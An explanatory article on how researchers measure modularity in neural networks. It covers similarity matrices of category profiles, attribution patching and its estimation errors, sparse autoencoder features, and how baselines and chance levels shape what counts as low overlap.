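# Measuring modularity in neural networks: category similarity matrices and what low similarity shows

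## What modular and monolithic processing mean

Modularity is the degree to which a neural network handles different kinds of input or task with separate parts. A network that uses one set of parts for arithmetic and another for Spanish text is modular with respect to those two categories, while a network that uses the same parts for both is monolithic. The parts of a typical network acquire their roles during training, so researchers have to measure modularity rather than infer it from the network's design. In a common method, they describe how the network handles each category, compare these descriptions in pairs, and treat low similarity as a sign of specialised parts.

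Whether capabilities have their own parts or share them matters to anyone who wants to remove or monitor one capability and leave the rest alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count concept erasure, knowledge editing and monitoring among the safety uses of research into a network's internals. All three should be easier to confine to one capability if it has its own parts. If capabilities share parts, removing one can damage another. When Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, switched off the neurons most selective for computer code in three language models, accuracy on mathematical word problems fell 16 to 24 percentage points further than when they switched off the same number of random neurons.

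### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input numbers represent something such as a text or an image, and the output might be one score for every word that could come next. The network computes the output through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and 1, the sum is 4. One common function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron outputs 4. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −2 and the neuron would output 0.

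A neuron's activation is the number it passes on for a given input. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces a list of 1,000 activations for each input, and much of what follows uses these lists.

The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network, whose first layers might learn to detect edges while deeper layers combine such features into faces or objects. Programmers don't specify these features. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

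In a standard network, arithmetic and Spanish inputs go through the same layers and weights. Some designs send inputs to different built-in sub-networks, but the interesting case is a network without them. In such a network, separate processing can only mean that some parts contribute to the answer for one category and contribute little or nothing for another.

An analysis also has to choose its unit, the smallest part it counts. This is usually one neuron in a layer. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) count individual weights instead, because two tasks can use the same neuron through different weights, and the weights do the computing.

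### The two ends of the scale

The modular end has a fairly exact description. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, imagine an ideal network in which subsets of neurons perform sub-tasks, under three conditions:

1. Each sub-task is necessary for good performance on the whole task.
2. Only one subset performs each sub-task.
3. Each subset performs only one sub-task.

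Suppose a network answers sums written out in Spanish, and the work divides into reading the words, adding the numbers and writing the result. In the ideal network, three groups of neurons do these three jobs. The network fails without the adding group, because the job is necessary and no other group can take it over. Hod and colleagues call such a group important. Its neurons should also respond to the same features of the input, here the quantities, a property they call coherence. Importance and coherence stand in for the three conditions. Checking those conditions directly would require a person to judge what each subset of neurons does, which is slow, but a program can score importance and coherence for thousands of neurons, as Hod and colleagues did with image classifiers.

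A network can fall short of ideal modularity in more than one way. If two groups of neurons can both add, removing either one may change nothing, even though both are specialised. If one group both reads and adds, removing it ruins both sub-tasks. In a fully monolithic network, every neuron contributes to every sub-task, so removing any group hurts all the sub-tasks about equally.

Most networks lie between modular and monolithic. For this reason, Csordás and colleagues treat specialisation as a continuous quantity, alongside reuse, which means that the network applies the same module each time it has to perform the same function. A network can also be more modular in some layers than in others, in which case a description of its modularity has to specify the layer. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small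 networks on five arithmetic rules at once and scored how far the influence of the important weights was concentrated on single rules. With a strong penalty that pushes dispensable weights to zero, the median score in the deepest of three blocks of weights rose from 0.52 to 0.88 between an early and a late stage of training, while the first block stayed weakly specialised. Without the penalty, the three blocks ended with scores between 0.28 and 0.38.

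### Wiring and work

Modularity can also be structural or functional. A network is structurally modular if connections are dense within groups of neurons and sparse between them, and functionally modular if different groups do different jobs. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network to test the natural expectation that the two go together.

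Their network has two equal sub-networks, each fully connected inside, with a fraction p of the possible connections between them. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the share of connections that lie inside groups with the share that random wiring would give. For this network it comes to

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is 0 when every cross-connection exists (p = 1) and rises to ½, the highest value two equal groups can reach, when none exist (p = 0). Q is about 0.41 when a tenth of the cross-connections exist.

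Each sub-network receives a picture of a handwritten digit. The whole network has to return one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. A natural way to divide the work is for each sub-network to recognise its own digit and pass on only whether it is odd or even. The sub-networks mostly did not do this. At a Q of 0.35, with about 18% of the possible cross-connections present, they could show little or no specialisation. On two of Béna and Goodman's three measures, specialisation began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections were present.

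Béna and Goodman found this pattern again with smaller sub-networks in a later article, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025). They also cite studies in which specialised function arose without modular structure. These are toy networks, and the exact thresholds probably mean little for a large language model. But a single counterexample is enough to show that we can't infer specialised function from structure alone.

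Functional modularity is harder to define. The 2025 article uses four properties from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of modules in the mind. A functional module carries out only part of a larger function, responds only to certain kinds of input, can be damaged without stopping other modules from working, and has limited access to information outside itself. Brain researchers look for selective responses to input by recording activity, and for independence under damage by studying injuries. Both kinds of evidence have counterparts in artificial networks, and a similarity matrix usually provides the first kind.

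### Reading a similarity matrix

Take an invented network and four categories: addition, multiplication, Spanish text and French text. For each category, a researcher picks out the 1% of neurons that seem to contribute most to the network's answers. This set is the category's profile. The similarity of two profiles is their overlap, from 0 (no neuron in common) to 1 (the same neurons). A similarity matrix sets out all the pairs:

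| | Addition | Multiplication | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Multiplication | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Spanish | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| French | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Every entry on the matrix's diagonal is 1 because it compares a category with itself. Two blocks of high values lie along the diagonal, one for the arithmetic pair and one for the language pair. The average similarity is 0.38 within the groups and 0.05 across them. In a monolithic network, the matrix would not have these blocks, and addition would overlap with Spanish about as much as with multiplication.

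Saying that this network has an arithmetic module and a language module can easily lead people to assume that it does arithmetic and processes language in separate places, and that an engineer could remove its arithmetic ability without affecting either language.

Published results show the same pattern. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in six language models, sorted into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The sets of most important neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks came from the same domain and by 3.0% when they came from different domains. The paper bases its conclusion that a modular architecture emerges on both this overlap and the loss of accuracy measured when the researchers interfered with the selected neurons.

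In the invented case, the matrix is the only evidence, and it covers only the selected neurons. The four sets together contain about 3% of the neurons. The remaining 97% or so could perform the same processing for all four categories without changing any entry in the matrix.

### Four claims that the blocks suggest

The tempting interpretation runs together four claims, each of which takes more evidence than the one above it in this table.

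| Claim | What it states for arithmetic and Spanish |
|---|---|
| Activity claim | The network's activity patterns differ between the two categories. |
| Unit claim | Different units are involved in the two categories. |
| Damage claim | Damage to the arithmetic units harms arithmetic and spares Spanish, and the reverse holds for the Spanish units. |
| Computation claim | The arithmetic units carry out a different computation from the Spanish units. |

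Functional specialisation means that a part of the network does work that one category depends on and others do not. Establishing it requires at least the damage claim.

The activity claim can hold even when the same neurons are active for both categories. For example, two neurons might have activations of 3 and 1 for arithmetic, and 1 and 3 for Spanish. An observer could tell from these patterns which category the network is handling, but both neurons are active in both cases. The unit claim would require activations closer to 3 and 0 for arithmetic, and 0 and 3 for Spanish.

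In large models, subjects can be distinguishable in a model's activity without having their own dedicated neurons. Armstrong and colleagues used a simple classifier to distinguish four groups of academic subjects by a model's activity, with more than 85% accuracy. Yet among 939,008 neurons in three models, none had more than 60% of its activity on a single subject group, where an even split would be 25%. Switching off the neurons most selective for one group also harmed the others. The harm to that group was on average at most 2.4 times the harm to the others. The corresponding ratio was 37 or more when the groups were English, Spanish, Chinese and code.

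A neuron may be active for a category and make no difference to the result, so the unit claim does not establish the damage claim. Armstrong and colleagues describe a dispute over this. In 2024, Tang and colleagues selected neurons by their preference for one language and reported that switching them off harmed performance in that language. In 2026, Le and Li intervened on neurons selected in the same way and measured a language-specific effect near zero. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that only a double dissociation, meaning selective damage in both directions, establishes separate machinery, and that different active populations are not enough. They add that a network without specialised neurons may still be modular, because its separable parts can be patterns across many neurons.

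The computation claim concerns what the parts do, not which parts they are. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis to artificial networks, explain the difference with a cash register. We can describe the register by its function (addition), by the steps it follows (such as adding the last digits first and carrying), or by the gears or chips that carry out those steps. Two registers side by side both add, even though they have separate parts and breaking one leaves the other working.

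Csordás and colleagues trained networks that turned out much like the two registers. The networks computed two sums, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each result, and each sum had its own inputs and outputs. The researchers then searched for the weights that each sum needs and found that the two sets hardly overlapped. In a recurrent network, which processes its input in steps, removing the first sum's weights cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left the other at 100%. Removing the second sum's weights cut accuracy on that sum to 2% and left the first at 99%. By the damage claim, this network is about as modular as a network can be. But both of its parts do addition, so it fails the condition of Hod and colleagues that only one subset performs each sub-task. The damage test doesn't show whether the two parts also add by the same steps.

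## Describing how the network handles each category

To make a profile of a category, a researcher runs the network on examples of it and turns the network's activity into a list of numbers, usually one per neuron, or into a set of selected neurons. Some methods record the raw activity. Others first compare it with activity on other inputs, which can partly determine how similar two profiles will be.

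Most of the examples here come from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions, and neurons process each position separately. The transformer outputs a score for every possible next token.

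### Mean activation

The simplest profile is each neuron's mean activation. Armstrong and colleagues calculate it for category c and neuron n as

M(c, n) = average of |activation of n| over all tokens in all texts of category c

The input is a collection of texts, and the output is one number per neuron. Taking absolute values keeps negative activations from cancelling positive ones. Here are invented means for three neurons:

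| Neuron | Addition | Multiplication | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Neuron A is very active for every input, so it dominates every profile. The cosine similarity of the addition and Spanish columns is 0.99, where 1 means that the columns point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. Neuron B is six times as active for addition as for Spanish, but this hardly affects the similarity.

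Real networks also give high values. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) compared activation profiles of Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, with those of eleven other languages. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the cosine was 0.890 for the closest languages and 0.755 for English, the most distant. The 0.755 could come from processing that all the languages share, or from a few neurons like A. Armstrong and colleagues remove the 0.1% of neurons with the highest mean activation over all categories before continuing their analysis.

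A mean also discards the timing of activity. A neuron that is very active on one token in a hundred can have the same mean as one that is slightly active on all of them. The mean also doesn't show whether the activity affects the network's answer, and a neuron's preference for a category can be a poor guide to that.

### Shares and ratios

To bring out neurons like B, Armstrong and colleagues divide each mean by the neuron's total over all K categories:

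share(c, n) = M(c, n) / [M(1, n) + M(2, n) + … + M(K, n)]

The output is again one number per neuron and category, now between 0 and 1. Neuron A has a share of 0.25 for each of the four categories, so it no longer distinguishes them. Neuron B has shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Neuron C has the same shares as B although it is a hundred times less active, because shares measure a neuron's preference among the categories, not the strength of its activity.

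Shares also limit how far two categories can overlap, because a neuron's shares sum to 1. If more than half of a neuron's activity belongs to Spanish, less than half is left for everything else. So if a researcher selects, for each category, all the neurons with a share above 0.5, no neuron can be in two of the sets. The Jaccard index, which is the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union, would then be 0 for every pair of categories in any network, even one that isn't modular at all.

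Armstrong and colleagues count a neuron as selective if its share for a category passes 0.6, but they build each category's profile from the 2% of neurons with the highest share for it. When the categories were English, code, Spanish and Chinese, only 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed 0.6, while the four sets together covered about 8%. Most of the selected neurons therefore had lower shares, and some overlap was possible. The largest Jaccard index between two sets was 0.0029, compared with about 0.010 (0.02 / 1.98) for two random sets of 2%. A higher share for one category leaves less for the others, so the sets should overlap less than random ones, and the low overlap is weak evidence of separate parts. The damage Armstrong and colleagues measured when they switched the neurons off is much better evidence.

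A ratio avoids this competition. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, compare a target set of inputs with a broad reference set:

score(n) = (mean |activation| on the target set) / (mean |activation| on the reference set + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Pochinkov and colleagues print the fraction with the reference set on top, but they select the highest-scoring neurons as relevant to the target, which only makes sense with the target on top. For a language model, the reference set was a large mixture of texts called the Pile, and the targets included biology, chemistry and computer code. The output is a set of neurons whose size varies, because the researchers remove high-scoring neurons until accuracy on the target has dropped by a chosen amount. In the language model Mistral 7B, they removed an average of 3.4% of the neurons,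 with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, assuming that is what the printed ± means.

Suppose a neuron's mean activation is 4 on biology, 3 on chemistry and 0.5 on the reference texts. Ignoring ε, it scores 4/0.5 = 8 for biology and 3/0.5 = 6 for chemistry, so it can belong to both sets. Because the score divides by activation on the reference texts, a neuron that barely activates on them can score high for many categories, even if its activation is negligible everywhere. This raises the overlap between those categories. A neuron that is similarly active on all text scores about 1 and is left out of both sets, so the biology and chemistry profiles don't show it even if both categories depend on it.

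### Attribution patching

Means, shares and ratios describe neurons' activity, but the question of modularity is about their contributions to the answer. Activation patching measures a contribution by replacing an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one neuron's activation with the saved value. If the score of "Rome" falls relative to that of "Paris", that neuron helped produce "Rome".

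Each replacement takes a separate run of the network, which soon becomes too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Attribution patching estimates the effect of all these replacements from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that also supplies the weight adjustments in training. In the form that Han and colleagues use, the score of neuron i is

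attribution(i) = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The input is a minimal pair, meaning two prompts that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. The answer score is the network's score for the original prompt's correct continuation minus its score for the alternative prompt's correct continuation. The gradient is the rate at which the answer score changes as the neuron's activation increases.

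Han and colleagues illustrate this with "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". The answer score is then the score of "are" minus the score of "is". Here are three invented neurons, with the gradient taken on the original prompt:

| Neuron | Original | Alternative | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: responds to the plural, affects the verb | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
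| Q: responds to the plural, no effect on the verb | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| R: responds equally to both, affects the verb | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neuron P's activations on the two prompts differ by 1.5, and multiplying this difference by the gradient, 0.4, gives 0.6. If the answer score on the original prompt is 3.0, giving P its activation from the alternative prompt should lower the score to about 2.4. Using the gradient distinguishes P from Q, which mean activation would have rated the same.

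Han and colleagues build a profile of each task by adding up each neuron's attributions over all the task's pairs (about a thousand for most tasks) and keeping the top 0.1% of neurons among those with a positive total. This leaves 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

A neuron that helps on some pairs and hurts on others can have a total near zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by averaging absolute values, which measures influence in either direction. When Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, applied the method throughout the early training of a small language model, Pythia-410M, the sets of neurons selected with and without signs had a Jaccard index of only 0.28. Two researchers who both report "attribution patching" may therefore be comparing rather different profiles.

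### Errors in the estimate

The formula assumes that an activation's effect is linear, but real effects are nonlinear. Suppose the answer score rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. The neuron has an activation of 3 on the original and 0 on the alternative. Replacing 3 with 0 would lower the answer score by 1, but the gradient at 3 is 0, so the attribution is also 0. Kramár and colleagues found that the formula missed effects in this way especially in the parts of the network that control attention.

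They also describe a second way to miss a component, which can happen when it affects the answer by two routes that almost cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the effect through later layers is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. If the second effect is estimated as 10% too large in magnitude, at −0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01, and the component may drop out of the profile.

How much these errors matter in practice depends on the task. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) plotted estimates against true patching effects for the connections in a small model that completes programming documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should have been. But ranking connections by these estimates recovered known mechanisms better overall than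 an established method that used true patching. The scores therefore seem more useful for finding candidates than for measuring their importance. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the highest-scoring components with true patching.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a more accurate variant based on integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the flat-line example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this average by the difference of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

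Even perfect estimates would miss redundant parts. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, replacing one at a time changes nothing, and both get a score of zero. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that methods of this type systematically miss such causes. In real models the loss is often partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of a removed component's contribution, leaving 30% visible. Copying activations from the original run into the alternative run finds both redundant neurons, but misses neurons that produce the answer only together. If two categories share a redundant pair, the measured overlap between their profiles can be too low.

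### What a minimal pair cancels

Neuron R in the table has the largest gradient of the three, but its activation is the same on both prompts. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's therefore gives R an attribution of zero and removes it from the profile. Setting its activation to 0 would lower the answer score by about 1.0, more than replacing P's activation would. R might detect English text or indicate that a verb comes next.

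A profile of "factual recall" made by patching covers only one contrast within factual recall. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It doesn't find the parts that establish that the answer is a country, since these work identically in both runs. The same prompt can also yield different profiles when paired with different alternatives. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre identifies the parts that handle the landmark, while translating the Colosseum prompt into Italian identifies the parts that detect the language.

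This affects Han and colleagues' tasks to different degrees. Their addition pairs differ in one of the numbers, so a neuron that only detects an addition problem can cancel out because it behaves the same way in both runs. In their propositional logic task, both prompts have the same premises, but "Which is right?" becomes "Which is wrong?". Neurons that compute the conclusion from the premises may therefore behave identically in the two runs. The profile would then contain mostly neurons that process the word "wrong" and use it to select an answer.

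Two such profiles, one for addition and one for social reasoning, may both leave out steps the categories have in common, such as reading the prompt and recognising a question. The profiles can therefore overlap very little even when the categories share much of their processing. Low overlap shows that the network handles the two contrasts with different neurons, which is not enough to show that it handles the two categories with different neurons.

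Neuroscientists use the same kind of subtraction to locate the brain's language network. They look for regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*). A region that responds equally to both doesn't appear in the result.

Two tasks can also overlap because they use the same contrast between two words. Li and Li included two tasks in which the network must choose a singular or plural noun after "this" or "these", one with regular nouns and one with irregular nouns. Before training, when the weights were random, the top 1% of neurons for the two tasks shared 15.3% of their members, compared with about 1% for random sets. An untrained network has learned no grammar, so this overlap must come from the inputs and the design of the network.

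The alternative is to use no contrasting input. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, score the weights of an image classifier by activation times gradient, averaged over images of a category. This amounts to comparing the input with zero activity, so weights that several categories share can still score highly. Most of the resulting category circuits overlapped heavily. This overlap doesn't isolate the effect of omitting the contrast, because each circuit contained roughly half of the weights, and two random halves already have a Jaccard index of about 1/3.

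### Positions and attention

Han and colleagues calculate attributions only for neurons at the last token of the prompt. A toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows what this can leave out. A network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". First, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Then a neuron there combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". A profile restricted to neurons would omit the first step. Categories that all use the same attention head could therefore have neuron profiles with nothing in common.

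When Pochinkov and colleagues removed enough neurons from an image classifier to cut accuracy on the target class by 80%, the damage became much less selective. They suspect that the attention layers, which they left untouched, still carried too strong a signal. Hanna and colleagues include attention by using circuits as profiles. A circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and blocks of neurons that suffices for a task when the researcher disrupts everything outside it. These profiles are coarser, since each block of neurons counts as a single component. A profile can also be a set of weights, found by training a mask that switches off the weights a task doesn't need.

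The choice of position can determine which layers appear at all. In a third task from Li and Li, an adjective separates the determiner from the noun, as in "this bad" and "these bad". The attributions in the first layer were exactly zero, whereas the tasks without an adjective had 39% to 45% of their selected neurons there. Li and Li don't settle on a cause, partly because inserting a random word in the same place did not have this effect. Position probably contributes, because neurons in the first layer of this family of models process only the current token. If that token is "bad" in both prompts, their activations can't differ.

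Armstrong and colleagues average activity over all positions. This avoids dependence on one token, but it mixes processing of the prompt with preparation of the answer. They avoided using the last token alone because of a pilot with multiple-choice questions. Activity at that token grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give (A, B, C or D), so a similarity matrix would have compared answer letters rather than the subjects of the questions.

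### Features from a sparse autoencoder

All of these profiles can use other units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns out of a large collection. The patterns are its features. If x is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern over the neurons, each f is the strength of that pattern on the current input, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many or strong features, so most strengths are zero on any one input. A category's profile can then consist of each feature's mean strength, or its attribution, calculated with f in place of the neuron's activation. Mueller explains that researchers use these features because they are easier to interpret than whole layers.

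Features can separate what neurons mix. Take again the two neurons with activations of 3 and 1 for arithmetic, and 1 and 3 for Spanish. With the patterns (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the activity becomes

- arithmetic: (3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)
- Spanish: (1, 3) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (−1, 1)

The two categories share one feature, and each has another of its own. Their feature profiles, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0.8. An autoencoder could instead learn each of the activity patterns, (3, 1) and (1, 3), as a single feature. Each category would then need only one feature, and the two profiles would not overlap. The penalty favours this solution because it uses fewer features. The same activity can therefore give a similarity of 0.8 or 0, depending on which features the autoencoder has learned. A feature profile also omits any activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

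Mueller discusses a 2024 study in which Marks and colleagues traced how a small language model predicts "4" after a numbered list that has reached 3. The features showed that what might be labelled as one behaviour combined two mechanisms, one that continues sequences in general and one that copies elements from earlier in the text. No earlier features appeared to lead to the feature for continuing sequences, because the analysis kept only features that noticeably changed the final answer. When Mueller traced that feature itself, he found that detectors for single numbers led to detectors for lists of numbers, which led to detectors for increasing sequences. A profile that ranks units by their effect on the answer can miss such preparatory steps, whether the units are features or neurons.

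### How a baseline fixes similarity in advance

Another common profile is the difference between two mean activity vectors:

v(c) = (mean activity on category c) − (mean activity on a baseline)

The method takes two collections of examples and assigns each neuron a signed number. Together, these numbers define a direction in the layer's activity. They don't measure the spread around the means, so a neuron gets a value of zero if half of a category's examples raise its activation and the other half lower it equally.

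Raw profiles all look alike, so subtracting a baseline makes sense. But the subtraction also changes the similarity between unrelated categories, by an amount that follows from algebra alone.

Often the baseline is the average of all the categories under comparison. Call the K profiles after subtraction d₁ to d_K, and suppose they all have length L. Because each is a deviation from the common average, they sum to zero, and so does the squared length of their sum:

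0 = |d₁ + … + d_K|² = K × L² + K(K − 1) × L² × (average cosine)

The first term comes from each profile multiplied by itself, and the second from the K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different profiles. Solving for the average gives

average cosine = −1 / (K − 1)

Subtracting the average profile from each category's profile can lower the cosine similarity between categories. With only two categories, the cosine is always −1 if their profiles differ. For example, the arithmetic and Spanish profiles (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6, but subtracting their average, (2, 2), leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which point in opposite directions. The average cosine is −0.33 with four categories and only −0.02 with 46, so the effect matters mostly in small comparisons.

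Subtracting the average profile from each category's profile makes groups look more opposed than they are. With four categories whose resulting profiles have equal length, the cosines of the six pairs must add up to −2. If addition and multiplication have a cosine of 0.8, and so do Spanish and French, the four cross-group pairs must average −0.9. This value follows from the subtraction and the high similarity within each group, so it is not evidence that arithmetic and language processing oppose each other. If the profiles differ in length, the exact average changes, but the cross-group cosines still tend to be negative because the profiles still sum to zero.

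A separate reference, such as a collection of general text, pushes the other way. Take two category means a and b and a reference r, all of length L and all at right angles to one another. The product of the two difference vectors is

(a − r) · (b − r) = a·b − a·r − r·b + r·r = 0 − 0 − 0 + L² = L²

Each difference vector has a squared length of 2L², so the cosine is L² / (2L²) = 0.5. The categories have nothing in common, so this similarity comes entirely from the −r in both vectors. If the reference has a different length R, the cosine is R² / (L² + R²), which approaches 1 as R grows and 0 as R shrinks.

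Four unrelated categories with means of equal length can therefore produce any of these matrices:

| Baseline | Cosine between any two categories |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Average of the four categories | −0.33 |
| Shared, unrelated reference of equal length | 0.5 |

Using shares introduces the first kind of baseline without explicitly subtracting means. Armstrong and colleagues rank neurons by their share minus 1/K, the share for a neuron with no preference. For each neuron, these differences sum to zero over the K categories, as the profiles d₁ to d_K do. With four categories and profiles of equal length, the average cosine is again −0.33, even if the network has no specialised parts.

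## Comparing two profiles and deciding what counts as low

Once each category has a profile, a researcher needs a measure of how similar two profiles are and a way to tell whether their similarity is low. Judging whether it is low is harder, because a similarity of 0.05 can be a hundred times what two unrelated profiles would have, or well below it, depending on the measure and the number of units in each profile. It can also be close to the highest value possible with noisy data.

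### Four measures of similarity

Some measures compare two sets of selected units, A and B. One is the Jaccard index, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. Another is

one-sided overlap = (units in both A and B) / (units in A)

Suppose the Spanish set has 100 neurons, the addition set has 400, and 80 neurons are in both. The Jaccard index is 80/420 = 0.19. The one-sided overlap is 0.80 as a share of the Spanish set and 0.20 as a share of the addition set. The Jaccard index looks low even though most of the Spanish neurons are also addition neurons, partly because it can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger, which is 0.25 here. For sets of equal size, a one-sided overlap of o corresponds to a Jaccard index of o / (2 − o), so two such sets that share half their neurons have an index of 0.33.

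Other measures compare whole lists of numbers. For profiles a and b,

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting from each profile its own average over all units. This differs from subtracting a baseline, which removes a different amount from each neuron.

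The four measures can disagree completely. Take two invented profiles over four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spanish | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the profiles over four units are (1, 2, 1, 2) for addition and (2, 1, 2, 1) for Spanish. Their dot product is 8 and each has a norm of √10, so the cosine similarity is 8/10 = 0.8. The correlation is −1, because subtracting the mean of 1.5 from each profile leaves (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which are exact opposites. The Jaccard index is 1 if we compare the sets of active units, since all four units are active for both categories. It is 0 if we compare only the top two units, which are 2 and 4 for addition and 1 and 3 for Spanish. The one-sided overlaps are also 1 and 0, because the sets are identical in the first comparison and share no units in the second.

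| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, active units | 1 | Are the same units active at all? |
| Cosine | 0.8 | Is activity spread over the units in similar proportions? |
| Jaccard, top two units | 0 | Are the strongest units the same? |
| Pearson correlation | −1 | Are units that are above average for one category also above average for the other? |

Someone could cite the 0 to argue that addition and Spanish use different units, or the 1 to argue the opposite. Both numbers are correct, so a report of "low overlap" has to specify the measure and the selection rule.

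Correlation removes the average level of a profile, but not the effect of individual neurons that are very active for every input. In the earlier example, where neuron A dominated every profile, addition and Spanish have a correlation of 0.99, as high as their cosine.

### Chance level for selected units

The chance level is the similarity that two unrelated profiles would have under the same selection rule. Suppose each profile is a random set of k units out of N. Each unit in the first set has a k/N chance of also being in the second, so the sets share k × k/N = k²/N units on average. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) uses this formula as a baseline for the built-in sub-networks that some language models choose between.

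If p is the selected fraction k/N, the sets share about pk units and together contain 2k − pk, so

expected Jaccard index ≈ pk / (2k − pk) = p / (2 − p)

| Selected fraction | Chance level of the Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 40% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

The chance level of the one-sided overlap is the fraction of all units that are in the other set. If the sets differ in size, cells in the same matrix have different chance levels.

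Leaving out this calculation can lead to the wrong conclusion. *SelectInfer* (2026), which proposes running language models on small devices by loading only some of their neurons, took the 40% most active neurons for each of several tasks. The sets for different tasks overlapped by 24% to 26%, and the paper concludes that each task reuses some neurons and also recruits its own. If this overlap is a Jaccard index, the chance level is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, in the middle of the observed range. If it is a one-sided overlap, the chance level is 0.40, above the observed values. Either way, the overlap is not evidence of reuse, because unrelated sets would share about as many neurons or more.

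The overlap between two random sets varies around the average. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible number of shared units, and *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) uses it to test whether the neurons for a label such as an emotion are the same in speech and in text. When the sets are small, the possible overlap values are far apart. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares sets of ten attention heads and puts the 95th percentile of random overlap at about 0.05, which corresponds to one shared head out of 19 distinct heads (1/19 = 0.053). Two random sets of ten out of 1,000 heads share none about 90% of the time, so zero overlap between two such sets is not evidence of separate mechanisms.

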